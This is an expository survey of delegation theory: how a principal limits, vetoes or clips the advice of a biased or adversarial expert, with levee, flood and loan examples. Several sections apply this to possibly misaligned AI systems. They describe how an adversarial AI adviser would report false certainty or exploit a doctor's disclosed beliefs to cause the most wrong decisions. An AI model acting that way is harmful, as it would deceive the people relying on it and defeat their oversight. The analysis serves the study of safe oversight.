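In *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) had people play two games in which an uninformed principal could either let an informed expert decide or hear the expert's advice and then decide. In the first game, the expert's favourite action was always the principal's least favourite, but they agreed about the other three. Principals almost always kept the decision, and experts told them the truth. The second game removed that action and changed the experts' payoffs so that they had a reason to lie in one of the two states. Theory predicted that the experts' advice would be useless and that principals would do better to delegate. Most principals delegated, but a fair number didn't, apparently because they expected some honest information. Some experts did provide it.

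The game with the bad action is a weak test of delegation because the principals could not forbid that action. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016) point this out in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*, and in their own experiment they let principals remove projects from the expert's menu. The payoffs in that experiment were as follows, with the principal's listed first.

| State | Project A | Project B | Project C |
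|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

The expert and the principal agree in the first three states, which are equally likely, and have opposed preferences in state 4. If state 4 is as likely as each of the others, letting the expert choose freely gives the principal an average payoff of 72.5.

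Talk is harder because an expert in state 4 wants to claim he is in state 3. If he always did so, a principal who heard "state 3" would expect 55 from project C and 60 from project A. She would choose A, so an expert who really was in state 3 would no longer want to say so. Without randomising, the best they can do is distinguish state 1 from the rest, which is worth 67.5 to her. Full delegation is better than talk when the probability of state 4 is between about 0.23 and 0.30. Below that range there is less conflict and the two are equally good, while above it she should let him choose from fewer projects.

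As predicted, principals in the experiment set tighter limits when their interests were less aligned with the experts'. But the experts' messages were more informative than this theory predicts. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof measured the experts' aversion to lying and the principals' credulity, and neither seemed to explain the result. The behaviour looked more like an equilibrium in which players randomise, and that equilibrium is better for the principal than the best menu.

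With four equally likely states, for example, she can respond to "state 3" by choosing C with probability 7/11 and A otherwise. An expert in state 4 then expects 80 from claiming state 3, the same as from claiming state 2 and getting project B. If he claims state 3 ten times out of eleven, she is indifferent between A and C, so she is willing to randomise. Her average payoff is 74.1, slightly more than from delegation. She gets the extra by keeping the decision and randomising, which she can't do if he picks from a fixed menu.

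### Delegating one decision or every decision

A principal may also have to decide whether to rely on an expert before she knows what decisions will come up. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* studies this problem for AI systems and finds that delegating everything differs greatly from delegating particular kinds of decisions.

If the expert shares her values and differs only in his beliefs, she should be willing to delegate every possible decision exactly when she totally trusts him. Total trust is a condition from Dorst and colleagues (2021). It means that if she learns only that he expects some quantity X to be at least t, she also expects it to be at least t, whatever X and t are. In symbols,

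E[X | his expectation of X ≥ t] ≥ t.

She needs this condition even when the choice is only between a gamble X and a certain payoff t. He takes the gamble whenever he expects at least t from it, so she would lose by delegating if her own expectation in those cases were lower than t. Dorst and colleagues proved that the condition is also enough for decisions with any number of options.

A decision maker can benefit from letting an expert choose even if she doesn't think his probabilities are exactly right. The paper describes an expert who gives rain a probability of 0.6 when it is certain to come and 0.4 when it is certain not to. She would do well to let him decide whether to take any simple bet on rain. He would turn down some bets that she would take if she knew what his forecast implied, but she would have turned those down without him too.

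If he may also have different values, delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment. For every pair of actions, if she would strictly prefer one after learning exactly what he believes and wants, he must prefer it too. If they disagreed about even one pair, she could face a choice between just those two actions, where the choice mattered only when they disagreed, and she would regret leaving it to him. The proof assumes that the range of possible decisions is rich enough to include such a choice.

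Few experts could pass this test, but the principal doesn't need one who can if she is delegating only certain decisions or is content to gain on average. The paper lists three things for her to weigh: accuracy (how good the expert's beliefs are), alignment (how close his aims are to hers), and reach (what he is able to do).

The earlier example of Alice and Bob shows how an expert's misaligned values can outweigh his greater accuracy. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get 0. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob learns one amount that isn't in the box. If he shared her values, letting him choose would get her 2.33 on average. But half the time he values the contents at 4 more than she does, and half the time at 3 less. Letting him choose therefore gets her only 1.92 on average, so she should open the box herself.

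In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but access to more boxes. Alice has access to three, whose contents average 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob has access to those and two more, which average 2.5 and 5. If each available box is equally likely to come up and they open only those whose average isn't negative, Alice gets 0.67 on her own and 1.9 by delegating. She would gain even if Bob charged a fee of 1.

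Reach is an advantage of direct selection that probability reporting can't fully reproduce. If Bob told Alice everything he knew, she would gain his accuracy but still couldn't open his boxes. The paper notes that delegating can be worthwhile even to someone who tries to minimise her payoff, if he has enough reach that his worst option is better for her than her best one. But reach can also give him worse options than any of hers, and an adversary would choose those.

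## Limiting the actions an expert may choose

The town can fix a menu of permitted heights in advance and let the hydrologist choose freely from it, instead of letting him build whatever he likes or taking the decision away from him. Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980) started the formal study of such menus, in which the principal cannot use payments and controls only the list of permitted actions. Alonso and Matouschek later characterised the best menu for a much wider range of preferences.

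### A cap on the levee

The hydrologist always wants the levee b metres higher than the right height θ, so the obvious limit is a maximum height, c. He then builds to θ + b when θ is at most c − b, and to c when θ is higher. The best single height for all θ between c − b and 1 is the midpoint of that range, (1 + c − b)/2. Setting c equal to this midpoint gives a cap of 1 − b.

With this cap the town still loses b² when θ is below 1 − 2b. Above that point the levee stays at 1 − b, and the error runs from b too high to b too low. The expected loss is

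b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3.

At a bias of 0.1, the cap is 90 centimetres and reduces the town's loss from 0.0100 to 0.0087. The cap matters more when the bias is large. At 0.4, the town loses 0.16 if he chooses freely, about twice what it loses by ignoring him, but only 0.075 with a cap of 60 centimetres. With the cap, delegating is better than ignoring him for any bias below 1/2, rather than only below 0.289. At a bias of 1/2, the cap is 50 centimetres, he always builds to it, and the town loses 1/12, the same as it would with no information.

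If the town doesn't know whether the expert wants levees b too high or b too low, it can permit heights between b and 1 − b. Only one of the two limits ever affects him, so the town's loss is the same as if it knew which he wanted.

A cap is a special case of interval delegation, where the principal permits every action between two limits. With squared loss and a constant upward bias b, an interval is the best menu if F(θ) + b·f(θ) never falls as θ rises, where f is the density of the right height and F its cumulative probability. The uniform distribution satisfies this condition because its density is constant. The density may also fall as θ rises, but not too steeply. At a bias of 0.1, it may fall by a factor of at most 2.7 over any ten centimetres. A smaller bias allows a steeper fall, which fits Alonso and Matouschek's finding that intervals are optimal when the parties' preferences are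 sufficiently aligned.

When the condition fails, a menu with a gap can be better. Suppose the right height is either 0 or 0.5, with equal probability, and the bias is 0.1. If the town permits only those two heights, he always picks the right one, because when no levee is needed he would like 0.1, which is closer to 0 than to 0.5. If the town also permits every height in between, he picks 0.1 when no levee is needed, and the town loses 0.005 on average.

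These results assume the town knows how likely each height is to be the right one. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who doesn't know this and judges a menu by its expected loss in the worst state. A cap doesn't help such a principal when the bias b is at most 1/2. If the menu contains any height a between b and 1 + b, the hydrologist will choose exactly a when the right height is a − b, and the town loses b². If the menu contains only lower heights, the town loses at least (1 − b)² when a full metre is needed, which is no less than b². For larger biases, the town does best by fixing the height at one half, for a worst-case loss of 1/4.

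The town can do better by choosing at random which heights to permit. At a bias of 1/2, for example, it could fix the height at 0.25 with probability 1/3 and otherwise permit any height from 0.5 to 1, which lowers the worst-case expected loss from 1/4 to 3/16. He et al. show that the best random rule always permits one low default height, always excludes the heights just above it, and sometimes permits an interval of greater heights. This rule reduces the worst-case expected loss to about 0.166 at a bias of 1/2. At a bias of 0.1, their formula gives 0.009999 instead of 0.01, so randomizing barely helps when the expert is only mildly biased.

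### Keeping a veto

Dessein found that a veto usually hurts the principal. To see why, suppose the hydrologist, whose bias is 0.1, proposes a height and the town can either accept it or build nothing. If he always proposed θ + 0.1, the town would infer from a proposal of 0.15 that the right height was 0.05. Building nothing is closer to 0.05 than building to 0.15, so the town would veto the proposal, as it would any other below 0.2.

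He therefore has a reason to make small needs look larger. In one equilibrium, the town vetoes every proposal below 0.4. When θ is below 0.1, he accepts that nothing will be built. When θ is between 0.1 and 0.3, he proposes 0.4, and the town accepts because the right height is then 0.2 on average, which makes 0 and 0.4 equally good for the town. When θ is above 0.3, he proposes θ + 0.1 as before. The expected loss is b² + 6b³, or 0.016, compared with 0.010 without the veto. The veto helps when θ is below 0.1, but it leads to levees up to 30 centimetres too high when θ is between 0.1 and 0.3.

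A veto is worth having when the conflict is extreme. Suppose an expert always wants to build a full metre. If the town can veto him and build half a metre instead, it can keep its average loss to 1/12 or less, compared with 1/3 if he decides. The veto is also worth having against a known adversary.

How well a veto works therefore depends largely on the default, the action taken after a veto. Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, proves that a principal who can choose the default can achieve any outcome compatible with the expert's incentives. In the levee example, a default of 0.9 gives the same result as the best cap. The town accepts proposals below 0.9, because each is only 0.1 too high and the default would be further off. It vetoes proposals above 0.9, because the right height is then 0.9 on average.

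*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) studies a proposer who wants a high action and offers a menu to an informed party, who can reject the whole menu and keep the status quo of 0. Suppose a government wants tall levees and knows that the town's ideal height is at least 0.3. A town whose ideal is exactly 0.3 would accept any height up to 0.6 rather than have no levee. The government therefore does better by offering only heights from 0.6 to 1 than by offering every height from 0.3 up.

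### Ruling out some decisions and making the rest

A town may be legally unable to hand over the decision but can still rule out certain heights in advance. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) calls this limited authority. Its example is a university that decides on tenure after hearing from the department. The university could delay the decision or offer more pay without tenure, but it commits to "up or out", meaning that the candidate either gets tenure or leaves, and then makes that choice itself.

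Ruling out decisions can make advice more precise. With a bias of 0.1 and no restrictions, the hydrologist could credibly say only "low" or "high", and the town's expected loss was 0.031. Suppose the town now rules out every height except 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The hydrologist recommends whichever is closest to the height he wants, so he recommends 0.3 when θ is between 0.1 and 0.3. The town realises that the right height is then 0.2 on average and would like to build that, but it has ruled out 0.2. Since 0.1 is no better than 0.3, it follows his advice. It also follows his other recommendations. Its expected loss is 0.0113, not much more than under full delegation.

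At a larger bias, limited authority can be better than full delegation. When the bias is 0.2, the town loses 0.0392 if it keeps only the heights 0.29 and 0.71, compared with 0.0400 if the expert builds what he likes. It could keep three heights and still follow his advice, but the spacing this requires would make it lose at least 0.043. Kolotilin and colleagues point out that this differs from ordinary cheap talk, where the principal always prefers the equilibrium with the most messages.

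The next table also shows what the town loses if it learns, before anything is built, that the hydrologist is an adversary. The table assumes that he can't build above one metre and that the town can't take back authority it has given away.

| Arrangement | Loss at a bias of 0.1 | Loss with a known adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Talk, no restrictions | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Expert chooses any height | 0.010 | 0.583 |
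| Expert chooses, cap of 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.516 |
| Expert chooses, town can veto and build nothing | 0.016 | 0.333 |
| Five permitted heights, town chooses | 0.0113 | 0.083 |

Limiting the expert to five heights gives the town most of the benefit of delegation and lets it ignore an adversary, because the list still includes half a metre, the height it would build without advice. The protection also depends on the town finding out that the expert is an adversary. If it keeps following his recommendations, he can use the same five heights to make it lose 0.443.

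### When the expert's preferences are uncertain

A principal may not know how her expert is biased. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) assumes that she knows only a set of preferences he might have, and that she wants the rule that does best under the worst of them. She delegates many decisions and can restrict them jointly. For instance, a school may not know whether a teacher is too generous, too harsh or too fond of extreme grades. It can fix how many students get each grade and let the teacher decide only who gets which. Any teacher who agrees that better students should get better grades will then rank them honestly.

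Suppose the town has N rivers, and the levee height each one needs is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 metre. The best list of heights for the hydrologist to assign, one to each river, is 1/(N+1), 2/(N+1) and so on up to N/(N+1). For two rivers the heights are 1/3 and 2/3. The expected loss per river is 1/(6(N+1)), which is 0.056 for two rivers and 0.017 for nine. Giving him more freedom can't improve the guarantee if the set of preferences he might have is wide enough. For example, he might care most about building as much as possible, and would then use the extra freedom the same way whatever the rivers needed.

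The list becomes a quota if the expert has to choose each height before measuring the next river. For two rivers, the best heights are 3/8 and 5/8, and the town gets about 19% of the value of full information, down from 33% when he can measure both first. Frankel needs a stronger assumption in this case, because two people who rank known rivers in the same way may still disagree about whether to give a middling river the higher levee or save it for the next river.

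If the principal knows that the expert has a constant bias λ, but not its size or direction, she can fix the total height. With squared loss, his payoff is equivalent to hers plus 2λ times the total height, so they have nothing to disagree about once the total is fixed. With N rivers, the loss per river is then 1/(12N), provided that he may choose heights outside the range from 0 to 1 when the total requires it. For ten rivers this is 0.0083, slightly less than the town loses with one river, a known bias of 0.1 and the best cap. If the principal knows the direction of the bias, a ceiling is the natural limit, and *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) extends caps to a ceiling on the weighted average of many actions.

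These guarantees fail against an adversary, because Frankel assumes that the expert, like the principal, wants higher actions in higher states. An adversary with a fixed list gives the highest levee to the river that needs it least. The loss per river becomes (2N − 1)/(6(N + 1)), but it stays below 1/3 however many rivers there are. For nine rivers it is 0.283, more than three times what the town would lose by ignoring him. A fixed total protects the town much less. With many rivers and heights limited to between 0 and 1, about half the rivers need less than half a metre, so he can build a full metre on those and nothing on the rest while keeping to the total. The loss per river approaches 7/12, the same as with no total.

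*Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) studies a principal who knows the expert's favourite action in every state but not what he will choose if that action isn't permitted. This ignorance undermines the earlier menu with a gap, which permitted only 0 and 0.5. That menu relied on the hydrologist preferring 0 to 0.5 when no levee was needed. If he hates levees that are too low, he may choose 0.5 instead, and the town loses 0.25. If the town had permitted everything from 0 to 0.5, he would have built his favourite, 0.1, and the town would have lost only 0.01.

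Filling in the gaps in a menu of permitted actions never lowers the principal's guaranteed payoff, as long as her own payoff has a single peak. So some convex menu, one that includes everything between any two permitted actions, is always optimal. If the action is a single number, such as a height, a convex menu is an interval. The proof relies on the fact that the expert might choose any permitted action that has no other permitted action on the straight line between it and his favourite. Filling in a gap puts milder actions between his favourite and the extreme ones, so he no longer chooses the extreme ones.

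A principal who is unsure of the expert's trade-offs should sometimes permit more actions than if she knew them. In one example, an action is a point on a disk of radius 1. The expert wants to match the state θ, while the principal wants λθ, which is in the same direction but closer to the centre. Suppose that every direction and every distance from the centre is equally likely, and that her loss is the squared distance between the action and λθ. If she knows he will pick the permitted point nearest θ, she should permit a disk of radius λ/(2 − λ), or 0.43 when λ is 0.6. If she doesn't know how he trades one direction off against the other, she should permit the whole disk when λ is above 1/2 and only the centre when it is below. With a smaller disk, he might choose a point in a different direction from θ, even though they both want θ's direction.

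This basic model also excludes an adversary, since his favourite levee is the one farthest from the right height. Alonso and colleagues extend the convexity result to a principal who knows only that the expert's favourite action lies in some set. If she knows nothing about his favourite, he might choose anything she permits. Filling gaps in the menu still does no harm, because the worst action is always at one end, but the best menu then contains a single action.

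### When the expert may be an adversary

The town can protect itself by narrowing the menu. Suppose it permits heights from 1/2 − w to 1/2 + w. An adversary always picks the wrong end and costs the town

1/12 + w/2 + w².

The more discretion an adversary has, the more harm he does. But if the expert shares the town's aims, the town's expected loss is only 2(1/2 − w)³/3, which falls as the menu widens. If there is a 10% chance that he is an adversary and he is otherwise unbiased, the best value of w is about 0.26, so the town should permit heights from 0.24 to 0.76. Its expected loss is then 0.036, compared with 0.058 if it permits the full range and 0.083 if it ignores him. With a narrow enough menu, delegating to such an expert is worthwhile as long as the probability that he is an adversary is below 1/2, not just below 1/7. Dworczak and Smolin derive a similar policy for reported probabilities,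 in which the principal replaces an extreme report with a more moderate one.

### Choosing a menu and choosing what to reveal

A principal can also influence a decision by controlling what the decision maker learns. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, this is mathematically the same problem as designing a menu of allowed actions.

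For example, a buyer gains s − t from buying a used car. The car's quality s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the buyer knows t. A dealer could publish a grade that tells him which quarter of the range the car is in, or a mechanic could let him choose one test of whether the car is above 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If t is 0.55, a buyer who sees the grades buys any car in the top two quarters, since the average quality in the lower of these is 0.625. If he has to choose a test, he picks 1/2, the cutoff closest to 0.55, and buys if the car passes, so he buys the same cars. If t is 0.65, he buys only cars in the top quarter either way. Removing the test at 1/2 has the same effect as merging the two middle grades.

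The general result requires states and actions that lie along a line. The person choosing must want higher actions in higher states, and each further increase in the action must be worth less to him than the last. When the menu is fixed rather than random, the matching information policy can reveal a state exactly or pool it with its neighbours, but it can't pool high and low states while separating those in between.

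A cap on the expert's action corresponds to revealing low states exactly and pooling all the high ones. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk use this correspondence to find the best price limit for a monopolist who knows his own costs. With linear demand and a single-peaked distribution of costs, the regulator should permit any price up to a cap. The cap should be higher if the firm can shut down, because a low cap would then make high-cost firms close, and their customers would lose the entire benefit of buying from them.

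Translating a problem with restricted actions into one with restricted information requires changing the payoffs, because actions and states swap roles. Suppose someone wants to match a state between 0 and 1 and learns only whether it is above 1/3. He chooses 1/6 if it is below and 2/3 if it is above. An expert who also wants to match the state, and knows it, but may choose only 1/6 or 2/3, switches at their midpoint, 5/12. Restricting actions therefore leads to different decisions from restricting information, even when the aim is the same. The equivalence also doesn't cover an adversarial hydrologist, who wants lower levees where the river needs higher ones.

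## How far to trust probabilities from an expert who may be adversarial

A narrow menu of levee heights protected the town from an expert who might be hostile. The same kind of caution works when he only reports probabilities, and Dworczak and Smolin work out how much of it is best. Their principal knows the probability α that he is honest and prepares for the worst in case he isn't. She chooses the decision rule that maximises

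α × (expected payoff if he reports honestly) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected payoff that any way of reporting could cause).

This total is her guaranteed payoff. A rule that responds strongly to reports raises the first term and lowers the second.

### A hydrologist of doubtful loyalty

Suppose the hydrologist knows for certain whether the flood will come, so an honest report is always 0 or 1. If he reports 0, the town does nothing. If he reports 1, it can evacuate, as it would if it believed him. It can also build the barrier, as it would if he had reported a probability just above one half, or ignore him and do nothing.

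| Rule | Payoff if honest | Payoff if adversarial | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore him | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Build the barrier after a report of 1 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 8.8α + 2.8(1 − α) |
| Believe him | 9.7 | 0 | 9.7α |
| Let him choose from all four actions | 9.7 | -20 | 9.7α − 20(1 − α) |

With the barrier rule and an honest expert, the town gets 6 in a flood and 10 in a dry season, for an expected payoff of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.8. An adversary reports a flood probability of 0 before a flood and 1 before a dry season, so the town gets 0 in a flood and 4 in a dry season, and its expected payoff falls to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8.

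Ignoring the expert is best when α is below 0.70, the barrier rule is best from 0.70 to about 0.757, and believing him is best above that. At α = 0.72, for example, the barrier rule guarantees 7.12, while ignoring him guarantees 7 and believing him guarantees 6.98. Letting him choose from all four actions is never best, and it beats ignoring him only when α is above about 0.909.

The town builds the barrier here only because it doubts him. It does so over a narrow range of α, because the barrier is best only for beliefs between 1/2 and 4/7. A town with many intermediate measures would move through them gradually as its trust grew.

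The same reasoning applies to evacuating and selling the houses for scrap, the worst action in the earlier examples. The town would do this if it believed a report of 1. Compared with an ordinary evacuation, selling the houses gains the town 0.03 on average if the hydrologist is honest and loses it 35 if he is adversarial. The town should therefore sell the houses based on his report only if α is above 0.9991.

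### Trusting moderate reports and clipping extreme ones

Dworczak and Smolin's main theorem is that every optimal rule amounts to choosing a trust region, a set of beliefs that the principal accepts at face value. If the expert's report is in the region, she combines it with her own information by Bayes' rule and takes the best action. If the report is outside, she replaces it with the closest belief in the region and acts on that.

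"Closest" has a particular meaning here. Let U(m) be the most the principal can expect if her belief is m. The distance from a report m to a trusted belief m′ is

D(m, m′) = U(m) − U(m′) − ∇U(m′)·(m − m′),

where ∇U(m′) is the slope of U at m′. Mathematicians call this a Bregman distance. The last two terms together give the height, at m, of the straight line that touches the graph of U at m′. Because expected payoffs are linear in probabilities, that height is what she would get by taking the action suited to m′ when the right belief is m. The distance is therefore her loss from acting on m′ if the report was true.

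For the town, a report of 1 is at distance 3 from a belief of 0.52, because in a flood the barrier is worth 6 and evacuation is worth 9. The same report is at distance 9 from a belief of 0.3, at which the town does nothing. A report of 0 is at distance zero from 0.3, because the town does nothing at either probability. (U has kinks where the town switches actions, but the loss is well defined between them.) The distance also depends on direction. If the right belief is 0.52 and the town acts as if it were 1, it loses 0.36 rather than 3.

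An adversary instead picks the trusted belief farthest from the truth, using the same measure of distance. That belief is always on the edge of the trusted region.

The first step of the proof is to discard bad responses. A response is everything the principal might do after a report, including how she would use her own information. If a response isn't optimal at any belief, some other response does better in every state, by the same argument that ruled out demolition and sandbags. The principal therefore gains by switching to that other response, whether or not the expert is honest.

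Suppose the set of responses that reports can trigger is fixed. An adversary can trigger any of them, so it makes no difference to him which report leads to which response. The principal can therefore match reports to responses as if the expert were honest, giving each report the response in the set that would be best if the report were true. This is equivalent to moving each report to the closest trusted belief.

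The remaining step is to show that the region can always be a single connected piece. Suppose the principal uses two responses, and a third is at least as good for her in every state as some random mixture of them. Adding the third doesn't help an adversary, because at least one of the original two already hurts the principal as much. The third may also suit some honest reports better. She can keep filling gaps like this until the pieces join, much as Alonso and his co-authors did with a menu.

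With two states, the region is an interval that contains the prior. Dworczak and Smolin solve one such case exactly. A doctor must decide whether to send a patient for more tests, and an AI system has read the patient's x-ray. Half of all patients are sick. The doctor gets 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. Her own probability that the patient is sick is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is the AI's, and their evidence is independent given the patient's true condition. For α above 1/2, the lower end of the trust region is

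(√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)) / 2α,

and the upper end is one minus that.

| Probability that the AI is honest | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None, she ignores it |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 |

Even if the AI is 99% likely to be honest, the doctor should treat a report that the patient is certainly sick as a 0.92 probability of sickness. An honest AI is rarely that certain, but an adversarial one would always report certainty if she acted on it.

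At α = 0.75, clipping guarantees the doctor 0.767, compared with 0.75 if she ignores the AI and 0.69 if she believes everything it reports. Believing everything beats ignoring the AI only when α is above 6/7. When the town considered letting an otherwise unbiased hydrologist choose the levee's height, and he had a 10% chance of being an adversary, its best menu was also 0.24 to 0.76. The two problems are mathematically the same because the doctor's Bregman distance is the squared difference between two probabilities.

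If missing a sick patient is worse than testing a healthy one, the trust region moves up, so the doctor trusts high reports more and low reports less. She already leans toward testing because of these stakes, so a high report changes her decisions less than a low one does, and a false high report does less damage.

### Following the rule without a commitment

A trust region works even if the principal can't commit to it in advance, unlike several of the arrangements for biased experts. Dworczak and Smolin prove that, if there are finitely many possible beliefs and private signals, the optimal rule is the best response to some adversarial strategy. If the principal expects that strategy and updates her beliefs normally, she will want to follow the rule after every report.

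In the flood example, the strategy is to lie every time. A report of 1 then comes from an honest expert before a flood or from an adversary before a dry season, so the probability of a flood after that report is

0.3α / (0.3α + 0.7(1 − α)) = 3α / (7 − 4α).

This reaches 1/2 at α = 0.70 and 4/7 at about 0.757, which are the beliefs at which the town switches to the barrier and then to evacuation. A town that had never heard of trust regions would therefore follow the optimal rule if it expected an adversary to lie every time. (If α were below 0.3, constant lying would give him away, because a report of 0 would then mean that a flood was more likely than not. He would have to tell the truth some of the time.)

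The adversary can't do better against this rule than by lying. Such a pair of strategies is called a saddle point, and at a saddle point the principal would gain nothing from learning the adversary's strategy in advance. She can also check that a proposed rule is optimal by finding an adversarial strategy that hurts her as much as possible under the rule, and to which the rule is her best response.

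When many reports are possible, the adversary has to spread his lies among them carefully. At α = 0.75, the doctor treats every report above 0.64 as 0.64. This is correct only if the adversary falsely reports 0.95 more often than 0.7, because an honest report of 0.95 would be stronger evidence. He never makes a false report inside the region, so she can take those reports literally. The doctor therefore gets exact information from moderate reports and loses precision only on extreme ones, whereas an expert with a known bias is vague about everything.

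Lahr and Winkelmann had already found a similar rule for a milder problem in *Fake Experts* (2019). A drug regulator hears from scientists, some of whom may be partisans who want the drug approved, or rejected, whatever the evidence. Partisans imitate the most confident honest scientists on their side. The regulator believes reports between two "expertise bounds" and treats any more extreme report as if it were at the nearer bound. Again, the regulator does this without committing to the rule in advance.

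Partisans do less harm than adversaries because they ignore what they know, while an adversary uses it against the principal. Suppose a dishonest hydrologist always predicts a flood, perhaps to help his brother-in-law's construction firm. The town should then build the barrier after a report of 1 whenever α is above 4/7 (about 0.57), whereas against an adversary α would have to be above 0.70. At α = 0.65, for example, building after a report of 1 is worth 7.33. A town that assumes a dishonest hydrologist is an adversary would ignore the report and get only 7.

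### How honest the expert has to be

With two states, a principal who plans for the worst case gains nothing from an expert who is honest with probability 1/2 or less. With more states, she may benefit even from an expert who is probably an adversary.

Suppose exactly one of an embankment's four sections will fail, and each is equally likely to. The hydrologist knows which. The town can reinforce one section, and its payoff is 1 if it picks correctly and 0 otherwise. Without advice, its expected payoff is 1/4. If it reinforces the section he names, its expected payoff is at least α, the probability that he is honest. His advice is therefore useful whenever α is above 1/4, which includes the case where he is 70% likely to be an adversary (α = 0.3).

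To make his reports useless, an adversary has to make each one equally likely in every state. Suppose one of N sections will fail and an honest expert always names it. When section k will fail, the report "section k" then has an overall probability of at least α, the probability that the expert is honest. For the report to be useless, it must be at least that likely in every other state too. The probabilities of the N possible reports add up to 1, so this is possible only if α is at most 1/N. With two sections, a lie points to the wrong section as precisely as the truth points to the right one, so they cancel out at α = 1/2. With four sections, a lie rules out only the section it names, and any of the other three could still be the one that will fail.

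Dworczak and Smolin define the minimal viable alignment as the level of α above which the adversary can no longer drown out the honest reports. They prove that for N states it always lies between 1/N and 1/2, and that every value in that range is possible. The exact value depends on what an honest expert might know. If he could tell only whether the failure will be upstream or downstream, the threshold would again be 1/2, even though there are four sections.

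The threshold isn't always low when there are many states, even if the expert knows a great deal. Suppose that every belief an honest expert might hold has an equally likely opposite, which differs from the prior by the same amount in the other direction. An adversary can then report the opposite of what he believes. At α = 1/2, an expert who makes a given report is equally likely to hold the stated belief or its opposite, and the two average to the prior. Dworczak and Smolin give a symmetric example in which the threshold is 1/2 however many states there are. In the embankment example, a report that names the first section with certainty has no such opposite, because an honest expert who always knows the answer never reports "any section except the first".

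Passing the threshold means only that reports carry some information. The principal is sure to benefit if every bit of information is useful to her, but some information is of no use to the town. At α = 0.6, a report of 1 raises the probability of a flood from 0.3 to 0.39, and the town still does nothing. Its threshold is therefore 0.70 rather than 0.5.

### Choosing between two actions

Clipping doesn't protect a principal who has only two actions and no information of her own. The bank in the earlier lending example wants to lend whenever the probability of repayment is above 2/3, so clipping a report of 0.99 to 0.7 wouldn't change its decision to lend.

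The bank might try lending only some of the time after a favourable report. Let G be its expected gain per applicant from approving exactly the loans it should, and L its expected loss per applicant from approving exactly the loans it shouldn't. If the bank always lends after a favourable report, it gains G on average with an honest officer and loses L with an adversary. Since the officer is honest with probability α, lending with probability p after a favourable report adds p(αG − (1 − α)L) to the bank's expected profit per applicant. The bank should therefore always lend after a favourable report if αG − (1 − α)L is positive, and never if it is negative.

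In the lending example, G is 1/6 and L is 2/3, so the bank should follow a possibly adversarial officer only if α is above 0.8, and otherwise lend to nobody. In general, the threshold is

max(G, L) / (G + L).

If G is larger than L, the principal's default without advice is to act, and the threshold shows when she should let the expert talk her out of it. The threshold is never below 1/2, and it is close to 1 if one action is nearly always better than the other. An expert who might be hostile is therefore most useful in two-action decisions that were close to begin with. No other details of the expert's information matter, and neither does the number of states, because the bank can't use the finer distinctions that more states allow.

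### Reports, menus and private information

The town's barrier rule gives the same result as letting the hydrologist choose from a menu of "do nothing" and "build a barrier", because in both cases he can bring about either of those actions and no others. The town gets 8.8 if he is honest and 2.8 if he is adversarial, whatever the value of α. Believing him fully is equivalent to adding evacuation to the menu, and ignoring him is equivalent to offering a menu with one action. As long as the town has no information of its own, choosing a trust region is the same as choosing a menu.

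The result changes if the town can also use the river gauge from earlier, which the hydrologist can't see. Acting on the gauge alone was worth 7.76. With α between about 0.63 and 0.90, the town's best rule is to do nothing if he reports 0 and, if he reports 1, to evacuate only when the gauge reads high. The town then gets 9.16 if the hydrologist is honest and 5.6 if he is adversarial. At α = 0.75, the guarantee is 8.27.

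If the expert chooses from a fixed menu instead of reporting probabilities, the town can get at most 7.3 at α = 0.75, which is less than the gauge is worth by itself. Letting him choose from the menu is better than relying on the gauge alone only when α is above 0.80, while his reports help whenever α is above 0.5625.

The town could also change the menu depending on the gauge reading. If it allowed only "do nothing" after a low reading, and either "do nothing" or "evacuate" after a high one, it would again be guaranteed 8.27. The hydrologist could infer the reading from the menu, but this wouldn't help him because he already knows whether the flood is coming.

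An adversary who is less certain can benefit from learning what the principal believes. Suppose the doctor tells the AI how likely she thinks it is that each patient is sick, and lets it decide the cases that are close enough to be worth the risk. An adversarial AI can then combine her evidence with its own to get as many of these decisions wrong as possible. If it has to report without knowing her view, it sometimes pushes her towards the right decision by mistake. Dworczak and Smolin find that the principal should therefore never disclose her private information to the adviser.

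But at α = 0.75, keeping the secret raises the doctor's guarantee only from 0.7663 to 0.7668. Nearly all the benefit comes from combining the two sources of evidence. An AI that decided every case without hearing from her would get only 0.75, no better than she does alone, even if it were certain to be honest. An advantage of probability reporting is that the doctor can combine the evidence herself and doesn't need a separate menu for each thing she might know.

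Like the bank, she has only two actions, but her own information also lets her respond to the AI's reports by degrees, which the bank could not do. When a report is stronger, she can test patients whom she herself suspects less. Her trust region can therefore grow gradually with α. At α = 0.75, no report from the AI can make her test a patient whom she thinks less than 36% likely to be sick.

Dworczak and Smolin suggest that, instead of clipping reports outside the trusted range, an organisation could send them for a second reading or a human signature. They mention a chest x-ray system that American regulators cleared for prioritising patients but not for making decisions by itself.

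### What the principal must already know

The rule depends on α, which is hard to know. If the town thinks α is 0.8 when it is really 0.6, it believes the hydrologist and is guaranteed only 5.82, when it could have had 7 by ignoring him. But a town that considers several values of α possible can use its average estimate for a single decision, because the guaranteed payoff is then linear in α.

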